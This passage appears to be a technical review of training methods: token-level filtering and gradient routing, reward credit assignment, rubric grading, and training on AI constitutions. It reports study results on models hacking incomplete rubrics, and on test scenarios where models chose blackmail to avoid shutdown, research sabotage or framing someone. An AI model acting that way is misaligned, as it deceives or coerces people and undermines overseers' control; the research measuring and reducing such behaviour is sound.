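Nobody can label billions of tokens by hand, so Rathi and Radford built their reference labels from another model's internal values. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks these values into features that people can often describe in words, and selected 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, so it would cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

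They used these labels to train a small classifier on the internal values of two language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. The classifier could therefore use later text to decide whether "virus" referred to a disease or a computer program.

The researchers then tried much coarser labels. A language model labelled whole documents or whole sentences, and each token received the label of its document or sentence. In an article labelled medical, even "the" would count as medical. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than one trained on token labels.

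A likely reason is that the errors average out over many documents. Suppose 95 percent of the uses of "catheter" are in medical documents, but only 20 percent of the uses of "the" are. A classifier trained on the inherited labels will learn to score "catheter" high and "the" low, even though no one has labelled either word.

Filters built from these classifiers still worked, but the shortfall grew with model size, up to 521 million parameters, the largest size tested. Small labelling errors seem to matter more in larger models.

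Token classifiers also learned better than document classifiers from a weak teacher's labels. Rathi and Radford labeled text with a classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model, then used those labels to train a classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model. The larger classifier became more accurate than its teacher at labeling tokens but less accurate at labeling documents. This may be partly because each document provides hundreds of labeled tokens to learn from but only one document label.

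### Wrong and missing labels

To measure the cost of errors, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. If r is the share of decisions flipped, the error rate becomes

0.11(1 − r) + 0.89r

so flipping a tenth of them raises it to about 19 percent. The slowdown on medical text fell steeply with the first added errors and then levelled off.

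A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to filter more text. This removes nearly all of the medical text along with much harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn other subjects from what remains. Filtering more improved the trade-off as models grew, but it made every model somewhat worse at everything.

Starting to filter late has a similar effect to missing labels, because the model trains on unwanted text before filtering begins. When filtering began 40 percent of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective.

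### Gradient routing

Filtering treats every unlabelled token as safe to learn. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that depends less on complete labels. The label determines which weights a text updates, rather than whether the model learns from it. If a text is labelled as unwanted, it updates mainly or only a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. Unlabelled text can update all the weights.

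Unlabelled unwanted text also tends to update the reserved weights, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. If the model has already learned from labelled documents to predict "1911" using the reserved weights, an unlabelled document with the same date produces little error, so the ordinary weights change little.

Cloud and colleagues tested routing on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned forests or trees as unwanted. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more than filtering did. When they labelled all of them, filtering made the model most resistant to relearning. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

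The effect can reach words that have no label. In a model with 700 million parameters, researchers routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "vaccine" and "RNA". After they deleted the part of the model those tokens were routed to and briefly retrained the rest, the loss rose by 0.182 on hazardous biology text and by 0.032 on ordinary web text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the calculation lowered the first figure only slightly, to 0.171. A label here influences similar content anywhere in the training data, however many tokens away.

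Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much knowledge leaks into the ordinary weights. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. With filtering, the model would have learned Spanish from all 144 million unlabelled tokens in the usual way.

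They also removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, using one topic label per article, so some biology remained in articles with other labels. At any given loss on other subjects, routing removed more of this knowledge than dropping the biology articles, alone or together with those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Routing needed about 5 percent more compute to match the general performance of standard training.

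Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own removable module. They measured how much of a subject remained after removal as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With half of the labels missing, that share was 60 percent for routing and 85 percent for filtering. With complete labels the two were about equal, and routing stayed close to filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since extended the approach to supervised finetuning of a 32-billion-parameter model.

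### What carries over to labels in the text

Token filters have an advantage over document filters because they mark the right text more precisely. This makes it more plausible that Korbak and colleagues' sentence labels worked better because of their accuracy rather than their closeness to the text.

Filtering experiments can't show how well a model would use a distant label. A filter acts equally on the first and last tokens of a book, but a label that the model reads at the start can affect the last token only if the model has learned to apply it over that distance.

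The two also serve different purposes. A developer who labels the Harrow Bridge post as unverified may want the model to learn both the date and that its source is weak. Dropping the post teaches the model neither, while masking the loss on "1911" removes the direct pressure to repeat the date but doesn't teach the model that the date is doubtful. A flag that the model can read may work better, as it did for the plausible errors in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

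Loss masking can also apply to the label instead of the content. O'Brien and colleagues masked the loss on their invented token, so the model read it but never learned to produce it. This model was much safer than an otherwise identical one that had learned to predict the token, though they could not explain why.

The classifier results are more directly useful, because a developer who has only document labels could train a token classifier on them and use it to put readable labels beside the passages they concern. The developer would first need to smooth the classifier's output so that each medical word doesn't get a separate label.

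## Reinforcement learning: crediting parts of an answer

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader can be a person, a program that checks the result, or another model. The score, or reward, is a label on the whole answer, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. When a long answer fails because of one sentence, the reward doesn't show which one. Working out which parts of an answer led to its reward is called credit assignment.

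### One score for every token

For a prompt x and an answer y, the basic update in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves the weights in the direction

(R(x, y) − b(x)) · Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

R is the reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. The difference, R − b, is the advantage. It multiplies the whole sum, so every token in the answer gets the same push up or down. GRPO, a widely used method, samples several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers pass, the advantage is about +1 for those and about −1 for the rest.

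The analogy with text labels fails here because the model doesn't read the reward. A label such as "unverified" is part of the text the model reads, so it changes the prediction p, whereas the reward only scales the update and can reverse its direction. Distance therefore doesn't weaken a reward in this formula. The first token gets the full advantage whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. The loss mask used in filtering is more like a reward, because it multiplies each token's loss by 0 or 1. A developer can still turn a score into a text label by writing it in front of a document, as Cui and colleagues did with quality words.

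### A 20-token error in a 1,000-token answer

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token history of the Harrow Bridge, and a checker fails it because one 20-token sentence has the wrong date. All 1,000 tokens get an advantage of −1, although the other 980 were sound.

Averaging over many answers corrects this. Suppose half of the model's answers fail because they contain the wrong date, and the other half pass. A sound opening sentence appears about equally often in both halves, so the upward and downward pushes on it cancel. The wrong date appears only in failed answers, so every push on it is downward.

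Giving every token in an answer the same advantage adds noise. If a harmless phrase appears in n answers, chance alone gives it an average advantage of about 1/√n, positive or negative. With 4 answers that is 0.5, half the size of the real penalty on the wrong date. With 400 answers it is 0.05. *OPPO* (2026) notes more generally that a constant advantage adds the reward's variance to the update at every position. If the gradients of different tokens are unrelated and similar in size, an update from all 1,000 tokens has 50 times the noise variance of an update from the 20 that matter, so it would need about 50 times as many answers to give an equally clear signal.

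Averaging can't separate the error from a phrase that always accompanies it. It also works only if some answers succeed. If every sampled answer has the wrong date, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Discounting and value estimates

Discounting is an old remedy that depends on distance. It multiplies the reward by a factor γ for each token between the current one and the end. With γ = 0.999, the first of 1,000 tokens gets 37 percent of the reward, and with γ = 0.99 it gets less than 0.01 percent. This suits tasks where late actions matter most, but in an essay it would penalise a sound closing sentence more than an early error. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) mostly considers the undiscounted case, γ = 1.

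A value estimate is more selective. Let Vₜ be the expected reward given the text before token t. *OPPO* defines the ideal credit for a token as the change it makes:

creditₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

If the history of the bridge's chance of passing falls from 80 percent before the wrong sentence to zero after it, the 20 tokens of that sentence share a credit of −0.8, and the tokens after it get zero. The credits add up to the final reward minus the expected reward at the start, so this method divides the total without changing it.

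V has to be estimated, often with a second network that learns to predict the reward. VinePPO, a method that *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews, instead stops an answer partway, has the model finish it several times, and averages the rewards. It did better than learned estimates on two math benchmarks. But nine continuations from each of ten points would mean 90 extra completions for one answer. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that restarting from the same text doesn't exactly restore the model's earlier state, because rounding differs slightly between runs. *RED* (2024) avoids the extra completions by applying an existing reward model to the unfinished answer and crediting each token with the change in the score.

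### Scores for reasoning steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward scores the steps that lead to it. Uesato and colleagues compared the two on math word problems in 2022. According to the summary in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), outcome training needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while process supervision substantially reduced errors in the steps. In 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step* and *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* made finer feedback a standard idea, the first for reasoning steps and the second for parts of ordinary text. Chan and colleagues note the drawback that people must give much more detailed feedback.

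Palandye and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, using different mixtures of the two rewards:

| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The process reward produced the best accuracy, but this isn't evidence about placement, because each answer still got a single number: the fraction of its steps that matched a reference solution. The gain came from partial credit, which gives a higher reward to an answer with three correct steps than to one with none. A small amount of process reward did worse than the outcome reward alone. The model trained only on process rewards also wrote longer solutions. In a sample of 45 problems, its reasoning was logically valid 22 percent of the time,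 compared with 40 percent after outcome training.

According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are also hard to exploit when a trustworthy program checks the answer, whereas a step grader is usually a learned model with biases that training can exploit. *CAPO* (2025) combines outcome rewards with step grading by giving every token the score for the whole answer, then adding finer adjustments. It keeps the outcome score dominant so that the model doesn't learn to write good-looking steps that lead to wrong answers.

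### Spreading the final reward by attention

Chan and colleagues divided the reward for an answer among its tokens without collecting new labels. They gave each token a share in proportion to the attention weight it received in the last layer of the reward model when the model scored the answer. They compared this with giving the whole reward at the last token and with dividing it evenly. They trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns a value estimate during training. Because this estimate is poor at first, the model may learn little about earlier tokens from a reward that arrives only at the end.

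| Task | Spread by attention | All at the end | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

The figures are average rewards over the course of training, so a method that learns faster scores higher even if it ends at the same level as a slower one. On summaries, the differences are within the margin of error. On dialogue, spreading the reward evenly achieved most of the gain, although it doesn't indicate which tokens mattered. Length also affected stability. When the film reviews had to be 140 to 160 tokens long, training with the reward at the end often collapsed, while training with either way of spreading it stayed stable. Chan and colleagues did not search widely for settings that might have prevented the collapse.

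Attention weights can't be negative, so a good passage and a bad one in the same answer both get credit with the same sign. Heavy attention is also a poor guide to contribution, since attention sinks receive a lot of it but contribute little. *SCAR* (2025) also points out the missing sign, and adds that attention in the last layer leaves out much of the work done in earlier layers. It instead uses Shapley values, which average the difference a piece of text makes to the score across many combinations of the other pieces. In three tasks, models trained this way learned faster and reached higher rewards than those trained with attention-based credit. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces how attention carries information to the final answer and gives extra weight to the top 40 percent of tokens.

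### Placing each reward on its own tokens

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of placement in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*. Their models received several rewards for each answer. A database query, for example, earned separate rewards for having the right format, running without an error and returning the right result.

To find the tokens relevant to a reward, they had the model process its finished answer twice, once with the information behind that reward in the prompt and once without it. For a query that failed to run, this information was the error message. They took the tokens whose predictions changed most as the relevant ones. The weight of each token was

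0.5 + 0.5 · (token's relevance / average relevance in the answer)

The weights average to 1, so they redistribute each reward without changing its total. The table compares average accuracy with that of a method that spread the same rewards evenly.

| Task | Rewards per answer | Model size | Spread evenly | Placed by relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 3 | 3B | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Database queries | 3 | 7B | 71.6 | 73.2 |
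| Following instructions | 5 to 13 | 4B | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Following instructions | 5 to 13 | 7B | 56.7 | 57.4 |
| Tool calls, non-live tests | 2 | 1.5B | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| Tool calls, non-live tests | 2 | 3B | 82.4 | 82.6 |

Shuffling the weights within each answer lowered the 7B model's accuracy on database queries from 73.2 to 71.0, slightly below its accuracy when the reward was spread evenly, so the benefit depended on which tokens got the credit. With two rewards, choosing where to place the credit mainly helped the models learn faster. After 10 training steps, the smaller tool-calling model produced the required format in 97 percent of test cases, compared with 2 percent when the rewards were spread evenly, but the final accuracies were close. On one of the instruction tests, the 7B model did better with even spreading, scoring 55.3 against 53.5, though runs varied by almost that much.

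An omission has no tokens of its own to penalise. When an answer lacked a required opening quotation mark, the method put much of the penalty on the first token, where the mark should have been.

Zhai and colleagues also tried using the information as text instead of using it to guide the reward. They gave a copy of the model a full reference solution, then trained the model to match the copy's predictions without access to the solution. Accuracy on database queries was 59.0 for the 3B model and 71.5 for the 7B model, lower than with placed rewards, even though the copy had more information.

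### One grade or many criteria

Many answers can't be checked by a program, so developers use rubrics, which they may derive from a constitution. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. A grader can read all the criteria and give one overall grade, or it can judge each criterion separately. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, the second method gives

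reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

An overall grade contains little information about any one criterion. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) proves this for a grader that compares two answers. With K equally important criteria, one overall comparison provides on the order of 1/K² as much information about a given criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. With ten criteria, a learner would need roughly 100 times as many overall comparisons to get the same information about one of them.

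Combining separate judgements can also improve accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) assesses a coding agent's success on three criteria: whether it met the requirements, produced the right output and avoided errors. Judging success by any one criterion was 75.2 to 76.4 percent accurate, while averaging all three was 78.3 percent accurate.

Adding up the judgements discards some of this information again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones. Suppose the right date for the Harrow Bridge is worth four points, and clear structure, polite tone and correct spelling are worth two each. An answer that gets only the date wrong still scores 60 percent. Criteria can also depend on each other. For example, an answer that names the wrong source shouldn't earn points for explaining why that source is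 weak. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a reward that accounts for such dependencies.

A rubric can also leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on incomplete rubrics made answers much longer, with many more factual claims, including incorrect ones. Better graders didn't solve this, because no criterion in the rubrics penalised those errors.

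### Criteria tied to passages

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) compares rewards for whole answers with rewards tied to passages. The researchers trained a small model to mark the tokens that determine whether an answer meets a criterion. They then added a reward for those tokens to the reward for the whole answer, which was either the fraction of criteria met or a pass or fail score that required meeting all of them. The table shows how often the trained models followed every instruction in a prompt on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

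| Model | Fraction met | Pass or fail | Fraction, plus passages | Pass or fail, plus passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% | 79.7% | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.2% | 76.2% | 74.5% | 79.5% |

Strict grading beat the more detailed fraction for two of the three models. A likely reason is that the fraction gives the same reward to answers that satisfy entirely different criteria, so it provides less information about what to change. Training with the fraction also became unstable for the Llama model. For that model, a pass or fail grade on the whole answer did better than the fraction even with passage rewards added.

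The passages still helped under both kinds of grading. Across all the tests, they raised the share of prompts with every criterion met by an average of 2.5 points and the share of individual criteria met by 1.6 points. Finding the passages added 8.5 percent to the computing time. The rewards had to be placed accurately. With random token weights, the Qwen3 model scored 70.4 percent on IFEval, compared with 83.0 percent with even credit.

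Some criteria apply to the whole answer. The marking model marks only the word "ride" and its neighbours when the instruction is to avoid that word, whereas it marks every token when the instruction is to write in capitals, so a passage-level reward then has no advantage over a reward for the whole answer.

### Long rubrics and the order of criteria

A grader that reads a whole rubric at once might overlook some of the criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with three inexpensive language models and nine sets of human-graded answers. Each model graded every answer twice, once reading the whole rubric and once reading one criterion at a time. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed practically equal accuracy and 7 were inconclusive. Reading the whole rubric was more accurate in two comparisons, by about 6 points each on essays by language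 learners, and less accurate in two others, by 5.3 and 4.5 points.

Individual verdicts were less stable than these averages. Changing the grading method changed 12 to 24 percent of them, although repeating a whole-rubric request also changed 7 to 14 percent. Separate grading took almost five times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for two of the models.

The order of the criteria has a clearer effect. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, and rotated the order of the criteria. A criterion's position changed its score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The average gap between the best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale across models and text types, and the largest gap was 0.80. Averaging scores over several orders improved agreement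 with human graders in half the cases, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. The prompts asked for scores without explanations, so graders that reason first may behave differently.

In GRPO, part of this bias would cancel. If a position lowers every answer's score by 0.5 points and all answers in a group have the same rubric order, subtracting the group's average removes the shift. Only shifts that differ between answers would affect training. Presentation can cause such shifts. When Xu and colleagues averaged over ten arrangements of the descriptions of the possible scores, instead of using a fixed one, the top-ranked of four answers changed for 15 to 41 percent of prompts.

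These rubrics had at most about ten criteria, so the results don't show how a grader handles 50. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that each added criterion gives the criteria more ways to interfere with each other, and that a rubric also encourages graders to ignore anything it doesn't mention. One way to shorten a rubric is to judge only the most informative criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, trained a small network to predict how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad. Models trained on half of the criteria, chosen using these predictions, scored within 0.1 points of models trained with ordinary GRPO on all of them.

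Some grading errors come from the rubric. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that rubrics written by language models often include requirements that the task never stated. When criteria overlap, an answer can lose points under several of them for one mistake. The developers reduced these problems by writing each rubric before seeing the answer and by marking criteria that apply only in some cases.

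### Learning a rubric from inline comments

Reviewers often comment on particular passages without stating their general criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover those criteria from the comments. A language model read comments on a set of documents and drafted a rubric that described when each concern applies, what to say about it and how it differs from similar concerns. The model then used the rubric to predict the comments on given passages, compared its predictions with the real comments, and revised the criteria that had led to mistakes.

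On new documents, another model scored the predicted comments from 0 to 10 by how well they matched the reviewers' concerns. The average over nine tasks was 2.90 without a rubric, 3.97 with three similar past comments instead of a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 with the final version. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any rubric. Keeping a record of which criteria had produced each prediction accounted for 0.15 points of the improvement from the first draft to the final version.

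Scores rose only slightly on the two tasks with naturally occurring comments, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The largest gain, from 1.18 to 7.43 in cybersecurity, was on generated comments that followed an existing rubric, which should be easier to recover than a reviewer's unstated preferences. The model was also given the passage each comment was about, so the scores don't show whether it could find the passages that need comments.

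## Constitutions and long safety documents

A constitution, which some developers call a model specification, sets out the values and rules that a developer wants a model to follow. It can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Its definitions, scope notes and exceptions act as labels on other clauses because they change what those clauses mean. A model that learns a rule without its exception learns a different rule from the one in the document.

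### A scope note and the rules it limits

A scope note near the beginning of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) limits the document to "mainline, general-access Claude models". The rules that follow usually just say what Claude should do. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new constitution*, puts the text at over 35,000 tokens, so a rule near the end can be more than 30,000 tokens from the note. Read on its own, that rule seems to apply to every model called Claude. If the text were split into training windows of 4,096 tokens, it would span nine windows, and only the first would contain the note.

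Losing this note might do little harm, but losing a definition can change which action a rule requires. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) wrote a charter for an imaginary shipping office that assigns crews to trading runs. Article 3 gives each run to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year and lists several tie-breakers. Article 2 defines which crews qualify and, among other things, requires a crew to have completed fewer than three runs that week. A model that learned only Article 3 could apply every tie-breaker correctly and still choose a crew that Article 2 excludes.

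### How a constitution enters training

According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company uses the document at several stages of training. Claude generates training data from it, including material that explains the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was probably also trained on the wording itself. Willison recounts that before Anthropic published the constitution, a user got the model to recite a long description of its values, and an Anthropic employee confirmed that the text was part of its training. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should explain how they make models follow a specification and report how well the models do so.

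A model that generates training examples from only one section of the constitution may leave out an exception stated in another section, and a longer training window can't restore it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic pipeline that splits the constitution into sections, writes conversations for them, and later rewrites each answer with the relevant section in the prompt. The paper's tests removed rewriting steps but kept the split, so they don't compare examples written from sections with examples written from the whole text.

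*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* avoided this problem by giving the whole constitution to the model that wrote its data each time the model wrote an example.

### Reflections written from a constitution

Their constitution has 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and the use of power. The method places short comments based on it throughout the pretraining data, in three steps:

1. A classifier scores each document in a 500-billion-token corpus for harm. The researchers select every document it rates as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. Together these make up 51.4 million documents, about 10 percent of the total.
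2. For each selected document, the researchers choose a random point and give a language model only the text before it. The model writes a first-person reflection that considers this text in light of the constitution and cites relevant articles by number. Reflections average 53 tokens.
3. The researchers insert the reflection at that point, after a special token that will later mark the assistant's turn in conversations. The loss covers the document and the reflection, but not the special token.

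The reflection comes after the text it labels. The researchers also blocked later tokens from attending to it and numbered those tokens as if the reflection weren't there. A reflection therefore can't warn the model about the text that follows, and only gives it practice at judging the text before it.

This design limits the distance between a reflection and the text it evaluates. Each selected document has its own window of about 2,000 tokens, so the two always share a window. The documents average 1,041 tokens, and the rule for choosing insertion points places the average reflection after about 570 tokens.

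Classifier errors probably do less damage with reflections written from the text than with a fixed warning tag. When the researchers had another model recheck documents with the highest harm score, it rated 61 percent of them as harmless. A tag would have marked all of these as dangerous, but a reflection can treat a harmless document as harmless.

### Early and late insertion

The main experiment trained five models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The training data included reflections throughout pretraining for one model, only in midtraining for another, and in both for a third. The other two models were trained without reflections for comparison. All five then had the same training on conversations.

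The researchers wrote 678 test questions, each with a scenario and four plausible actions, only one of which follows the constitution. They also used existing dilemmas in which at least one choice involves a risk such as deception or power-seeking. They measured which option each model assigned the highest probability, because models of this size often give noncommittal answers when they respond freely.

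The model with early reflections chose the constitution's answer 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.2 percent for a standard model. The table shows the percentage-point advantage of early reflections on harder tests. The smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Test | Over late reflections, 1.7B | Over late reflections, 3B | Over no reflections, 1.7B | Over no reflections, 3B |
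|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constitution questions | 7 | 14 | 6 | 18 |
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | 4 | 19 | 2 | 18 |

The training data did not include the dilemmas, so the larger gain on them suggests that the model learned more than the text of the articles. Its priorities also changed. Both models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other three favored learning and creativity, neither of which appears in the constitution.

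Early insertion did not help with everything. Late reflections protected at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The standard model made the fewest risky choices on dilemmas about resisting human correction. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact gaps could change with a new run.

The comparison may not isolate timing either. In the late version, the researchers masked the loss on the documents, which the model had already learned in the ordinary way, and trained only on the reflections. In a separate test with small models, masking the loss on harmful documents throughout pretraining removed most of the gain on constitution questions. Learning a document and its reflection together may therefore matter, as well as learning them early.

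### Dependence on later conversations

Most of the benefit appeared only after training on conversations. At the end of pretraining, the model with early reflections scored 52.1 percent on the constitution questions and the standard model 49.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in risky choices grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points after the conversation training.

The large advantage of early reflections on the dilemmas depended on conversations that matched the reflections. To create these, the researchers had the same language model answer 300,000 prompts in the same first-person voice, again with the constitution in its prompt. The advantage disappeared when they used the original answers instead. Jailbreaks against the model with both early and late reflections also succeeded 39 percent of the time with the original answers, compared with 12 percent with the matching ones.

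A further test deals more directly with rules that later training leaves out. The researchers chose five articles and, for each one, removed every conversation that cited it. The standard model then never cited the missing article, while the model with early reflections still cited it, on average 21 percent as often as after the full set of conversations. Some knowledge of the article from pretraining therefore reached the assistant's answers, but most of the citations depended on the conversations.

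Later training on chemistry texts made every model follow the constitution less well, though the models with early reflections still followed it better than the others. Mixing in safety conversations equal to 5 percent of the chemistry examples reversed most of the decline.

### Where to put a reflection

The researchers tested placement with the 1.7-billion-parameter models by moving each reflection to the end of its document. This clearly lowered accuracy on the constitution questions, made jailbreaks marginally more successful, and slightly reduced risky choices on the dilemmas. The last difference means little, because all the methods had similar results on the dilemmas at this model size.

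Random points give the model practice at judging text at any depth, which is a likely reason accuracy is lower when reflections come only at the end. With end-only reflections, the model can learn to treat the end of a document as the cue for making a judgement. The researchers chose random points partly to prevent position from becoming a cue.

But the test compares varied positions with a fixed one, not short distances with long ones. It also had little room to show an effect, because even the standard recipe scored only 37 percent at this size, compared with 26 percent without reflections and 25 percent for guessing.

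When the reflections were written in the third person or replaced with summaries, the model performed much like the standard model on the constitution questions. Adding reflections only to harmful documents, or only to harmless ones, made the model worse at both following the constitution and resisting jailbreaks. These results suggest that the benefit depends on practising the assistant's own judgement on varied text, not just on adding comments to documents.

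### Documents about a constitution

A developer can also train a model on documents that discuss the constitution, usually after most of pretraining is done. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on generated documents of this kind and on generated fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, then briefly on ordinary conversations. In a test where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Neither the documents nor the stories targeted that scenario.

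Kutasov and colleagues also converted several sets of documents into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. They suggest that a model mostly learns facts from ordinary documents and learns how to use them from conversations.

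Even then, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they think. A model can learn what the constitution requires of Claude without fully applying it to itself. In this respect, the name "Claude" resembles a scope condition that the model has to treat as applying to itself.

Studies have found different results on how long the effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits persisted in a small Claude model through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training on papers, news articles and stories about AI systems that choose between good and bad actions, with the reasons for each choice. According to Baines and colleagues, the effects of that training tended to disappear when the model later trained on reasoning, and the training did not clearly improve the model's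 behavior in realistic chats and agent tasks. The difference may come from the later training, since reinforcement learning for harmlessness rewards some of the behavior that the documents teach.

A short specification avoids much of the distance problem. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) worked from a short bulleted list of traits for Gemini 3 Flash. They found that training on conversations that demonstrate the traits instilled them robustly, even in unfamiliar situations. But a short list can't contain many exceptions, so the model has to infer more.

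### Rules with and without reasons

Anthropic's earlier constitutions listed standalone rules, while the 2026 version explains the reasons behind them, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026). In related work on answers that include reasons, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of conversation and measured how often it chose blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

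| Training conversations | Amount | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The AI turns down similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI turns them down and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

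The second and third rows show the same kind of good action, but the answers with more ethical reasoning worked much better. To produce those answers, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, such as one about openness and respect for rules, then removed it before training. The instruction may have improved the answers in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ethical reasoning.

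The advice conversations came from the pipeline that splits the constitution. Without the final rewriting step, the model made misaligned choices 19 percent of the time. Writing the data with the relevant part of the constitution in view therefore made a large difference.

These experiments compare answers rather than constitutions, but stating a reason beside each rule might still help with missing qualifiers, because a model trained on the reason for a rule has some basis for inferring where the rule stops applying. Testing this would require training models on two versions of the same constitution, one with reasons and one without, and asking each model about exceptions that neither version states.

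### Clauses that later training does not demonstrate

Exceptions are especially likely to be missing from later training, since most ordinary cases don't involve them. Baines and colleagues tested what happens to missing clauses, using a charter with seven clauses and finetuning examples that required only five of them. They first trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about the whole charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and then finetuned the models on the examples, which all followed the charter.

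The models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully whether or not they had seen the charter documents. The documents helped only with the other two clauses, raising correct use from 19 to 53 percent for GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, and from 26 to 37 percent for Gemma 3 27B.

Many of the charter documents contained examples of AI dispatchers applying the clauses. When the researchers replaced the examples for the two missing clauses with descriptions of the same total length, the gain shrank in both models. They give the reduction as "a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean the share lost or the share kept.

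A similar experiment used an invented programming language with eight unusual rules. Finetuning demonstrated four of them, and models of every size used the other four less as finetuning went on. Later training can therefore weaken rules it doesn't demonstrate.

A few contrary finetuning examples can do more damage. A model trained on charter documents and finetuned only on cases where the charter and maximum profit led to the same choice followed the charter 90 percent of the time when the two conflicted. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 finetuning examples with cases that favored profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13 percent. Yet the model's answers in conversation showed about as much knowledge and endorsement of the charter as before.

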